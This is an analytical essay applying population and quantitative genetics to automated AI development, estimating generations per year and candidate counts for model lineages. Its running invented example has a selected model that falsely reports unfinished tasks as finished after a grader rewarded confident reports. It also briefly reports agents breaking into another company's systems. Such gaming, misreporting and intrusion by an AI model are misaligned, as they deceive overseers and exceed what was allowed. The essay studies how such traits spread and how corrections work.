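# Population size, generation count and selection strength in automated AI development

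## Selection and design as two causes of change in AI systems

Automated AI development is AI research and engineering in which AI systems propose, build or test much of what goes into later AI systems. Developers who work this way still have a designed intent, meaning the traits they want a system to have, which they write into specifications and train for. But they also try many versions, keep a few and build on those. Later versions can inherit any trait of the ones that were kept, so a trait can spread through successive AI systems even though nobody designed it. Population genetics, which studies changes in how common heritable variants are, and quantitative genetics, which studies measured traits such as height or milk yield, have had equations for this kind of change for decades.

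Suppose a laboratory makes 100 variants of a model, runs them all on one benchmark of programming tasks, and builds its next model from the variant with the best score. The laboratory chose that variant for its score, but the next model may also inherit traits that the laboratory didn't measure. The winning variant may report unfinished tasks as finished more often than the other 99 do, because the automatic grader sometimes gave credit for a confident report. It may also happen to have a quirk that has nothing to do with the score.

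In this example, the 100 variants are candidates, the one the laboratory keeps is a parent, and a round that produces successors from existing systems is a generation. Systems connected by descent form a lineage.

### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents (inheritance). For AI systems, differential fitness means that variants are copied at different rates. The 100 variants meet all three conditions because they differ, the laboratory copies one and drops the other 99, and the next model resembles the one it came from.

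None of the conditions in the list requires life. If individuals with more of some trait leave more successors, and the successors keep part of it, the trait's average will normally rise. Lewontin pointed out that the conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance or require scarcity, since two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. He also described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues with bare RNA molecules in a test tube, supplied with raw materials and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced new variants. When the experimenters added a chemical that slows RNA synthesis, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant variant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of variant to original would grow about 40,000-fold in an hour if the raw materials lasted.

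Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the same conditions to AI systems and argued that selection will favour selfish ones, though that claim depends heavily on who decides what to copy. He also pointed out that a successor can inherit some traits without being a copy, because developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

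In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) requires parent and offspring to be more alike than two individuals picked at random from the two generations. Several of his other points apply well to AI development. Variation need not be random, so selection can act on variants that somebody proposed for a reason, although it then explains less of the result. The distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology, so it doesn't matter that the laboratory picks its winner on purpose. Only the trait has to be heritable, not the advantage it brought. If the laboratory repairs its grader after the first round so that false reports of success no longer earn credit, the next generation has still inherited the tendency to make them.

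### Selection among systems and training within one

Most AI training is gradient training, which adjusts a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to its input. At each step, the algorithm calculates which small changes to all the weights together would lower the error on a batch of examples, then makes those changes. It repeats this many thousands of times. Because there is only one set of weights throughout, there is no population whose members could vary and be copied at different rates, as selection requires.

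The mathematics of the two processes overlaps. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) brings learning algorithms and natural selection under one general form. But a training run of a million gradient steps should not be counted as a million generations, because the whole run takes place between one parent and one successor.

In practice, selection and design are interleaved. If a team saves 20 snapshots of a training run and continues from the one with the best score, it is selecting among 20 candidates that gradient training produced. If a model writes many answers to a question and the team trains it on the best of them, the team is selecting among answers, and there is still only one system. A process counts as selection among systems if someone compares whole systems and lets only some of them contribute to what comes next.

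Gradient training can also instil unwanted traits. The training signal causes these, so the fix is a better signal. A trait that came in with a selected candidate may need a different fix, such as changing how candidates are chosen.

### The breeder's equation

The simplest estimate of what selection does in one generation is the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the average of a trait among the chosen parents minus its average among all candidates. The heritability h² is the share of a parent's deviation from the average that reappears in its successors. R is the response, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

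In an invented example, the 100 candidates report an unfinished task as finished 10% of the time on average, and the winner does so 16% of the time. The selection differential, S, is then 6 percentage points. If the winner's successors inherit half of that excess, the heritability, h², is 0.5 and the response, R, is 3 points, so the next generation starts at 13%. Geneticists call this a correlated response, because nobody selected for the trait and it rose through its correlation with the score.

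In a plot of offspring's trait values against their parent's, the best-fitting straight line has slope h². The line therefore predicts that parents S above the average will have offspring h² times S above it. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* gives this derivation for organisms with two parents, using the midpoint of the two parents' values in place of the single parent's.

*The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* reports that red deer females that gave birth earlier in the year left more offspring, with a selection differential of −1.37 days. The heritability of birth date was only 0.17, and the predicted response was about a quarter of a day per generation, or roughly a day and a half over the 45 years of the study. Although selection was clear, the predicted change was small because offspring inherited little of the difference and deer generations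 are long.

The equation is an approximation and can fail. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, stresses that its validity relies strongly on a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of the parents' genotypes, which nobody can observe directly. Habits need not follow a bell curve across model variants, especially when a few variants have a fault that the rest lack.

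Selection on a heritable trait can also fail to change its average, as Godfrey-Smith shows with six imaginary individuals, three short and three tall. The tall ones have more offspring on average, and tall parents on average have taller offspring. Yet the average height doesn't change, because seven of the twelve offspring come from one tall individual, and three of those seven are short. For AI systems, too, the relevant heritability is the one for the parents that the laboratory actually chose. The winning candidate might make false reports because of a prompt or a tool that the laboratory doesn't carry over to the next model.

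### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a more general equation, which holds exactly for any two groups linked by descent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to this one:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a candidate's value for some trait, and Δz̄ is the change in the average of z from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is a candidate's share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so w averages to 1. Δz is the change in the trait from a candidate to its successors, Cov is a covariance, and E is an average over all candidates. The change in the average equals the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, plus the average change from parents to successors, weighted by each parent's relative fitness.

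The first term, selection, is positive when candidates with more of the trait get more successors. The second, transmission, covers any change in the trait between parent and successor. The proof starts from the new average of the trait, which is the average of w(z + Δz). This splits into the average of wz and the average of wΔz. Because w averages to 1, subtracting the old average of z from the average of wz leaves the covariance of w and z.

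In the laboratory example, the winner has w = 100 and the other 99 candidates have w = 0. The average of wz is 16 and the average of z is 10, so the selection term is +6. This is the selection differential S. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* also uses this name for the covariance term. The successors start at 13%, 3 points below their parent, so the transmission term is −3 and the total is +3. When successors keep only the fraction h² of a parent's deviation and nothing else changes them, the transmission term equals −(1 − h²)S, and the two terms add up to h²S, as in the breeder's equation.

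Critics have called the Price equation empty because it follows from definitions alone. Gardner reports that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing without further assumptions, but he values it because it defines selection for any population and separates it from everything else. This section uses "selection" in the same sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* contrasts this sense with a "capacious" usage, in which selection means Darwin's whole cycle, including inheritance.

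Design enters through the transmission term. Biologists can usually ignore this term in genetics because DNA is copied faithfully and mutations are random with respect to what would be useful, as Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*. People who pass on a song or a story forget parts of it, simplify it and improve it, and they tend to do so in consistent directions. AI developers make even more directed changes when they retrain the successor towards a specification and patch the faults they have found. Increasingly, AI systems propose the changes themselves, which is the situation Harris (2026) models in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Any change made on purpose between parent and successor belongs in this term, even if it does not bring the system closer to what its designers intended.

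Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations to show how the terms combine. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and copied them without bias. In another, they chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In the last, they preferred teachers with complicated songs, but the songs still grew simpler because forgetting removed more complexity than selection added. The three curves of average complexity look almost the same. So if a trait becomes more common from one AI model to the next, the trend alone is not enough to determine whether selection or training produced it. To find out, a laboratory would have to measure the trait in the candidates it dropped, the candidates it kept, and the successors.

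The two terms can also cancel. Godfrey-Smith borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals differ in wealth. The richest have the most offspring and heritability is 0.74, so all of Lewontin's conditions hold. But offspring tend to be poorer than their parents. The selection term is +0.11 and the transmission term is −0.11, so the population does not change.

### The question

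Brandon's example is close to what developers hope for, where selection pushes a trait the wrong way and they push it back. They can do this only if, over a given number of generations, deliberate design and correction move the trait back at least as far as selection moves it away from what they intended.

In the laboratory's case the designed intent is a model that never reports unfinished work as finished, so the whole rate counts as deviation. Call the fraction of the deviation that developers detect and remove in each generation the correction rate, c. One generation then looks like this, in percentage points:

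| Correction rate | Average before | Selection term | Lost in inheritance | Removed by correction | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +6 | −3 | 0 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 10 | +6 | −3 | −1.3 | 11.7 |
| 0.4 | 10 | +6 | −3 | −5.2 | 7.8 |

The two losses together make up the transmission term, but only the correction is deliberate. The rate of false reports holds steady at 10% if the correction rate, c, is about 0.23. Small differences in c have larger effects over more generations. If every winner's rate of false reports is again 6 percentage points above its rivals' and half of that difference passes on, a correction rate of 0.1 raises the rate to about 21% after ten generations, approaching a limit of 27%. A correction rate of 0.4 lowers it towards 4.5%. Real selection would not stay so constant, since it needs fresh variation in every round.

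An answer for actual AI development needs five quantities:

- Generations: how many rounds of succession fit into the period in question.
- Parents: how many candidates contribute to each new generation. With a single parent, a quirk unrelated to the score can spread by luck, a kind of change that geneticists call drift.
- Selection strength: how far the chosen parents stand above the average in score, and how closely the unwanted trait goes with the score.
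- Heritability: how much of a parent's deviation its successors keep, which will differ between a successor that starts from the parent's weights and one that takes over only its data, its code or its training recipe.
- Correction: how much of the deviation developers find and remove before the next round begins.

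## How many generations of AI systems fit into a year

The ten generations of the hypothetical laboratory in the previous section could take ten years or less than two hours, depending on what the successors inherit. A developer can rewrite an agent's instructions in minutes but needs months to train a large model from scratch. AI companies run several of these cycles at once, with the short ones inside the long ones.

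### Round length for four kinds of inheritance

A base model is the product of pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. A new base model usually starts from random weights but inherits its predecessor's architecture, training code and much of its data, which is the inheritance without copying that Hendrycks described. The data can include text written by earlier models, including other companies' models. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint thinks these probably include other AI laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers.

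Companies don't always say whether a release uses a new base model. If we guess that a new whole number in the name marks a new base model, OpenAI took a little over a year to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6. One or two generations a year is a reasonable working estimate.

**Post-trained releases.** Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A company can post-train one base model several times, or continue from a model it has already released. Either way, the successor starts from existing weights and usually reuses the recipe and data. The release dates below suggest that each round takes 8 to 11 weeks.

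**Agent code and prompts.** An agent is a model plus the program around it, which includes its standing instructions (the prompt) and its tools. Rewriting an agent changes the program but not the model's weights, and the successor inherits an exact copy of the program's text apart from the edits. Each round is an edit followed by a test on a batch of tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, went through 80 rounds in about two weeks. Agent code can also stay in use longer than the model it was written for, since a team may move its prompts to the next model unchanged.

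**Programs inside an automated search.** A language model proposes changes to a program, a computer scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further proposals. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way, and the length of its runs depends largely on how long one test takes. With a one-minute test, a search could complete 1,440 generations in a day. Testing a thousand programs in parallel would make each generation larger without increasing the number of generations.

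| What is new in each round | What passes on | Length of a round | Rounds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Recipe, data, code | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 2 |
| Post-trained release | Usually weights, with recipe and data | 8 to 11 weeks | about 5 to 6.5 |
| Agent code and prompts | Text and code | 4 hours to a week | 52 to 2,190 |
| Program in a search | Program text | 1 minute to 1 hour | 8,760 to 525,600, if the search never stopped |

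The round lengths for agents and searches are illustrative, and the yearly counts come from dividing a year by those lengths. But real searches stop once a program is good enough. The developers then use that program and discard the rest, so for a lineage of models the whole search amounts to one change in the recipe.

### Two release lines

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and, according to its published list of releases, GPT-6 Astra 392 days later, on 3 September 2026. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came out in between, making seven steps that averaged 56 days each, or 6.5 a year. The last step, from GPT-5.6 on 9 July to Astra, also took 56 days.

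This count includes one model per version number. OpenAI also released variants, such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The *November 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its assessment of that model's risks before release. Counting every variant would shorten the average step, but a side branch doesn't add a generation to the main line.

After GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. The seven days between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol are very little time to train and test a large model, so OpenAI was probably working on both at once. GPT-6.2 Astra, however, came roughly 10 to 12 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, with no GPT-6.1 Astra in between.

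OpenAI's release list doesn't show which of these steps were descent in the sense of one model starting from another's weights. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* states that OpenAI trained the two models "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra", but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether they share Astra's weights. Over the seven steps from GPT-5 to Astra, weights could have passed from one release to the next anywhere from zero to seven times. At every step, the new release probably inherited some data, code and methods.

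Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5, its report on the model's abilities and risks, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The intervals were 84 and 69 days, an average of about 77 days, or about 4.8 generations a year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so each joint release counts as one generation. Anthropic calls version 5.2 an upgrade, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that it started from the weights of 5.1.

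Customers move to new models quickly. The Hürriyet Daily News article *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter.

Counting only public releases also misses some models in a line. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, found three recent models that the company had not released. Their training runs finished in July, in August–September and in September–October. If each run finished in the middle of its period, they finished about 38 days apart on average.

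A generation may be longer than those 38 days. Biologists measure generation length as the average age of parents when they have offspring, which can be longer than the time between births. Anthropic built the three models over about six months, so the work on them may well have overlapped. If a model takes four months to build and can inherit weights only from a finished parent, a line of descent gains three generations a year, even when the company finishes a new model every 38 days.

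### Lo and Zhao's assumption

Theoretical work usually just assumes a generation length. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems whose spread depends on human support and humans whose numbers depend on how AI systems behave. They define an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment and assume it lasts three months to a year, which means one to four generations a year. With human generations of 25 to 30 years, this gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation.

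Both release lines above moved faster than that. At one release every 56 days, 25 to 30 years would hold 163 to 196 releases. But if several releases come from one full training cycle, Lo and Zhao's range may still be right for the cycle they have in mind. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), their companion paper, defines a generation more loosely, as a "model or agent improvement cycle". A rewritten prompt could then count as a generation, and the number of generations in a year could rise a hundredfold with no change in what the laboratory does.

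The definition of a generation also affects Lo and Zhao's results. In one version of their model, humans help AI systems only by restoring them after a failure that hits a whole lineage at once. Selection can then sustain only a limited share of behaviour that benefits humans. The limit is the probability of such a failure per cycle divided by the fraction of a lineage's resources that the helpful behaviour uses. If a failure occurs in 2% of yearly cycles and helping uses 10% of resources, the limit is 20%. If the same year is split into four cycles, the chance of failure per cycle drops to about 0.5% while helping still uses 10% of each cycle's resources, so the limit drops to 5%. Lo and Zhao note that the limit depends on how one defines an AI generation.

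### Whether automation shortens the cycle

The companies' own figures show AI systems doing a fast-growing share of the work. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's account of the prospectus. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that early in 2026 Claude carried out almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it carried out about a quarter, under human supervision. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn.) OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, the first such rating for one of its public models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra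 и Sol* (2026).

These figures measure the inputs to research, not how fast it progresses. Anthropic has a formal threshold for faster progress, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect capabilities to progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and that automation be a plausible cause.

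In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", which is below the threshold of a sustained twofold acceleration. Cotra reports that in early November the company told investors it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Rodriguez writes that a later filing describes Anthropic as crossing it, partly because of what the company expects from its next models.

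In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

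The main evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR combined Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks into an index and compared its growth before and after October 2025. The index grew 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks was an acceleration of about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) was not the cause.

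Anthropic's estimates had been rising towards METR's figure. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5 and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that the rate otherwise did not change.

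The philosopher Toby Ord reads the index similarly. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which tends to bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he gets an acceleration of about 1.4. Rodriguez reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was never METR's main reason and is only the part Anthropic did not redact. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions and agreed that AI is speeding up the research, though he said "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

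There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, which could mean the company was partly catching up. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and the growth rate before October 2025 may have been unusually low. Some acceleration still seems very likely, and a factor between 1.4 and 2 fits most of the public evidence.

None of this shows that generations have become shorter. Progress per year equals the number of rounds per year multiplied by the gain per round. A company could double its pace by running twice as many rounds or by doubling the gain from each, but only more rounds would give selection more generations to act in. On Ord's reading, Mythos is an example of a larger gain in one round.

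The release dates give little evidence that rounds are getting shorter. OpenAI's step from GPT-5.6 to Astra took exactly as long as its average step since GPT-5. The second step in Anthropic's Fable line was 15 days shorter than the first, but this is a single comparison and the difference could easily be chance. The 38-day spacing of the unreleased models may be better evidence, but there is no earlier internal series to compare it with.

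### What sets the shortest possible round

Staff at Anthropic reported in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, a figure that METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, rounds would shorten by much less than a factor of 12. Suppose a 56-day round has 14 days of design and coding, 28 days of training and 14 days of evaluation. If only design and coding became 12 times faster, they would take about one day, and the round would take 43 days. If they took no time at all, the round would still take 42 days, and a year would hold 8.7 rounds instead of 6.5.

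Training is hard to shorten because each step needs the weights that the previous one produced. Extra chips can make a step faster or let it use more examples, but with diminishing returns. Companies also tend to use extra chips to train larger models. According to Hürriyet Daily News, each new Claude model has to be bigger than the last, with more data and computing power.

Compute also limits the number of rounds, because every trial run and every large training run draws on the same stock of chips. A company that trains three models at once finishes each one later than if it had trained that model alone. AI systems can loosen this limit by making the training code more efficient or by picking better experiments. METR found no bottleneck in compute, data or ideas that seemed likely to prevent faster progress within the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its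 understanding had changed several times during the work.

Evaluation also takes time, and it takes longer as models become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company gathered further evidence and ran additional tests of Astra's ability to find and exploit security flaws before releasing it. But tests before a public release don't necessarily delay the next generation, because a company can use an unreleased model in its research, as Anthropic's staff already did, or train a successor from it. The only tests that add to the time between generations are those the company requires before it lets a model contribute to the next one.

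A pause lengthens a round if it stops training. In August 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. A single two-week pause, a quarter of a 56-day round, has little effect on the yearly count because the remaining 351 days still fit 6.3 rounds. A two-week pause in every round would lengthen each round to 70 days and reduce the count to 5.2 a year.

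GPT-6 Astra arrived on the usual schedule, 56 days after GPT-5.6. The pause may not have affected a model that was already far along, so the delay should appear in later models. The gap of 10 to 12 weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra fits this, though one long gap could have many causes. There is little sign that Anthropic's rounds slowed. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that on 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic still finished a training run in September or October.

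### Counts over five years

The figures in this table are calculations from assumed round lengths, not forecasts by any of the sources. Five years is 1,826 days.

| What is new in each round | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 (one a year) | 10 (two a year) | 20 (one every three months) |
| Post-trained model | 15 (four months each) | 33 (56 days each) | 113 (rounds shrink to two weeks) |
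| Agent code and prompts | 261 (one a week) | 1,826 (one a day) | 10,956 (one every four hours) |

For base models, the low and high figures are the two ends of Lo and Zhao's range. For post-trained models, the low figure assumes that work on each model starts only after its parent is finished, and the middle figure assumes that OpenAI's average continues. The Fable line's average of 77 days would give 24 generations. At the middle rate, the invented laboratory's ten generations take about 18 months.

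The high figure for post-trained models is based on a first round of 56 days, with each later round 10% shorter than the one before until rounds last two weeks. This two-week floor affects the total more than the 10% reduction does. Without a floor, the combined length of all rounds would never exceed 56 ÷ 0.1 = 560 days, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into about a year and a half. With the floor, rounds reach two weeks after about 14 months and stay at that length. A floor of four weeks would reduce the total from 113 to about 62.

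The agent counts hold only if developers keep rewriting the same agent for five years. If a new model makes the old instructions useless and the team starts again, the count restarts from zero.

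## How many candidates compete and how few become parents

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000. In September, OpenAI announced that roughly 10,000 agents had worked together for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Geneticists would call these census sizes, meaning the number of individuals that exist at one time. But selection depends much more on how many individuals differ in ways their successors can inherit, and on how few become parents.

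### Running copies and distinct variants

OpenAI describes the agents as copies of one unreleased model, so they all had the same weights. Copying the weights of the most successful agent would have reproduced the original model. The selection differential in the weights is therefore zero, however many copies compete. Nearly 100 agents had spent about 50 hours on a related problem before the main attempt, and the increase to 10,000 agents added no new set of weights.

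The copies came to differ in other ways. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, the agents worked in groups that could communicate, and they could run code. Two agents could therefore soon have quite different contexts (the text a model works from at a given moment). The agents arrived at a proof, but nobody had independently verified it at the time of these reports.

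How long such a difference lasts depends on where it is stored. An agent's context disappears when the agent stops, unless something saves it. Notes can outlast the agent if later agents read them. Code can last for years if a team adds it to the program that trains its models. A company can also train its next model on the text that successful agents wrote, which turns a difference in context into a difference in weights.

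An agent at Anthropic can influence the next model by writing better training code. This makes the agent a source of new variants, but the candidates are the training runs that use its code. We can infer little about the number of variants from the number of agents, since 30,000 agents could be testing thousands of separate ideas or working out the details of a few.

Agents that share weights also share faults. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their descendants all carry whatever those few happened to carry. A model that runs as thousands of agents is a founder in this sense. If it tends to report unfinished tasks as finished, every copy has the same tendency, although some contexts will bring it out more than others. Comparing the copies won't find one whose weights lack it.

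### What the companies disclose about candidates

To count as a candidate for the next model's parent, a system has to differ from its rivals in weights, data, code or recipe. There are several ways to produce such differences:

- Separate training runs, which can differ even with the same recipe because they start from different random numbers.
- Checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during one run.
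- Data mixtures, which contain different proportions of, say, code, books and web pages.
- Hyperparameter sweeps, which try many combinations of the settings that developers fix before training, such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be.

The agent counts from Anthropic and OpenAI don't show how many runs, checkpoints, mixtures or settings either company compared for a given model, or how many it kept.

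The published evidence does not establish how many candidates compete per model, so any calculation has to assume a number. METR's review of Anthropic might have narrowed the range, because METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed the company's researchers. But Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details of what drives the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat.

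The number of candidates depends on what one counts. Suppose a team tries every combination of five data mixtures, five learning rates and four random starting points, for a total of 100 small training runs. If it saves 20 checkpoints from each run, it has 2,000 sets of weights, though checkpoints from the same run may differ very little. If it uses the experiment only to choose a recipe, meaning a data mixture and a learning rate, it compares just 25 candidates, with four trials of each, and none of the 2,000 sets of weights becomes a parent.

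Full-sized models are much scarcer because each uses so much computing power. The three unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic came from about six months of work. One succession therefore probably has fewer than ten full-sized candidates, while small experiments could easily provide hundreds.

### Effective population size

The effective population size, N_e, is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation by chance as fast as the real one does. In the idealised population, each successor's parent is picked at random, with every candidate equally likely each time. A real population's N_e is usually smaller than its census size because some individuals leave far more descendants than others.

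For haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene and here have one parent each, the formula is:

N_e = (N − 1)/V

N is the number of candidates, and the next generation also has N members, so the mean is one successor per candidate. V is the variance in the number of successors per candidate, or the average squared distance from that mean.

The formula comes from the chance that two randomly chosen successors share a parent. A candidate with k successors accounts for k(k − 1) ordered pairs of siblings. Since k averages 1, adding these up over all candidates gives N × V sibling pairs, out of N(N − 1) pairs in total. The chance of choosing a sibling pair is therefore V/(N − 1). In the idealised population that chance is 1/N_e, and setting the two equal gives the formula.

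In the invented laboratory from the first section, one candidate has 100 successors and the other 99 have none. The winner is 99 above the mean and each of the others is 1 below it, so V = (99² + 99 × 1²)/100 = 99, and N_e = 99/99 = 1. With 30,000 candidates and one parent, V would be 29,999 and N_e would still be 1.

| Parents chosen from 100 candidates | V | N_e | Diversity left after ten generations |
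|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, with 50 successors each | 49 | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 5, one with 80 successors and four with 5 each | 64 | 1.5 | less than 0.01% |
| 5, with 20 successors each | 19 | 5.2 | 12% |
| 20, with 5 successors each | 4 | 24.8 | 66% |

Diversity here means the chance that two candidates differ in a trait that doesn't affect selection. If nothing creates new differences, it shrinks by the fraction 1/N_e in each generation. The two rows with five parents show that this loss depends on how evenly the parents contribute, as well as on how many there are. A laboratory that keeps five models but builds four fifths of its next generation from one of them loses diversity faster than one that builds equal shares from two models.

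### Family trees of open-weight models

The best public data on ancestry come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. The trees are based on entries in which developers can name the model they started from when they upload a new one.

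One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Granite had 18 children. Five were fine-tunes, which are versions trained further, and 13 were quantizations, which are copies with less precise weights that need less memory. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, so all 128 later descendants trace back to those two. One of the two had many more offspring than the other.

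The whole collection is similarly concentrated. It has 191,072 recorded links from a parent to a fine-tune, and 119,795,843 pairs of fine-tunes share a parent. Since 191,072 fine-tunes make about 18.3 billion pairs, two fine-tunes picked at random share a parent about once in 152 times. The rate would be the same if about 152 models had been parents and each had the same number of children. An average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings.

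The figure of 152 is not strictly an effective population size, because the collection pools image models with language models and covers several years. The figure is probably lower among models that do the same kind of work, since most pairs from different fields cannot share a parent.

Most of these lineages are also short. About 21% of the fine-tunes (40,922) have a recorded grandparent, and about 6% (10,965) also have a recorded great-grandparent. The rest are direct children of a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent. Some models are nearly 40 generations below the root of their tree, counting every kind of derivative. All these figures depend on what developers chose to record. For instance, two models of different sizes from the same company often appear unrelated even if the company built them with the same data and code.

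Laufer and colleagues also compared the descriptions of related models, including their licences, languages and tasks. The licence changed in 15% of the steps from parent to child and the task in 23%. Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, because they had changed in the same direction rather than at random. For example, children tended to list fewer languages than their parent, and often only English.

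Laufer and colleagues call these one-way changes "drift", but in population genetics drift means random change with no preferred direction. In the Price equation, a change from parent to child is part of transmission. These changes are also in how developers label their models, which may differ from changes in how the models behave. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from software that fills in the descriptions, since about 30% of derivative models have a description that mentions automatic generation.

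### How a trait spreads by luck

Suppose that 20 of the laboratory's 100 candidates have a neutral trait, meaning one that has no effect on the score, such as a habit of agreeing too readily with the user. The winner has a 20% chance of carrying the trait. If it does, and the trait is heritable, every successor has it after a single round, which geneticists call fixation. There is an 80% chance that the trait vanishes in that round instead.

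Using more parents doesn't change these odds, but the quirk takes longer to spread or vanish. In any population without new variation, all candidates eventually descend from a single member of the original group. If the trait is neutral, each of the 100 candidates is equally likely to be that ancestor, so the chance of fixation is still 20%. With an effective size of about 5, the quirk will usually take several generations to spread or vanish. During that time, the developers can notice that only some candidates have it and choose a parent without it.

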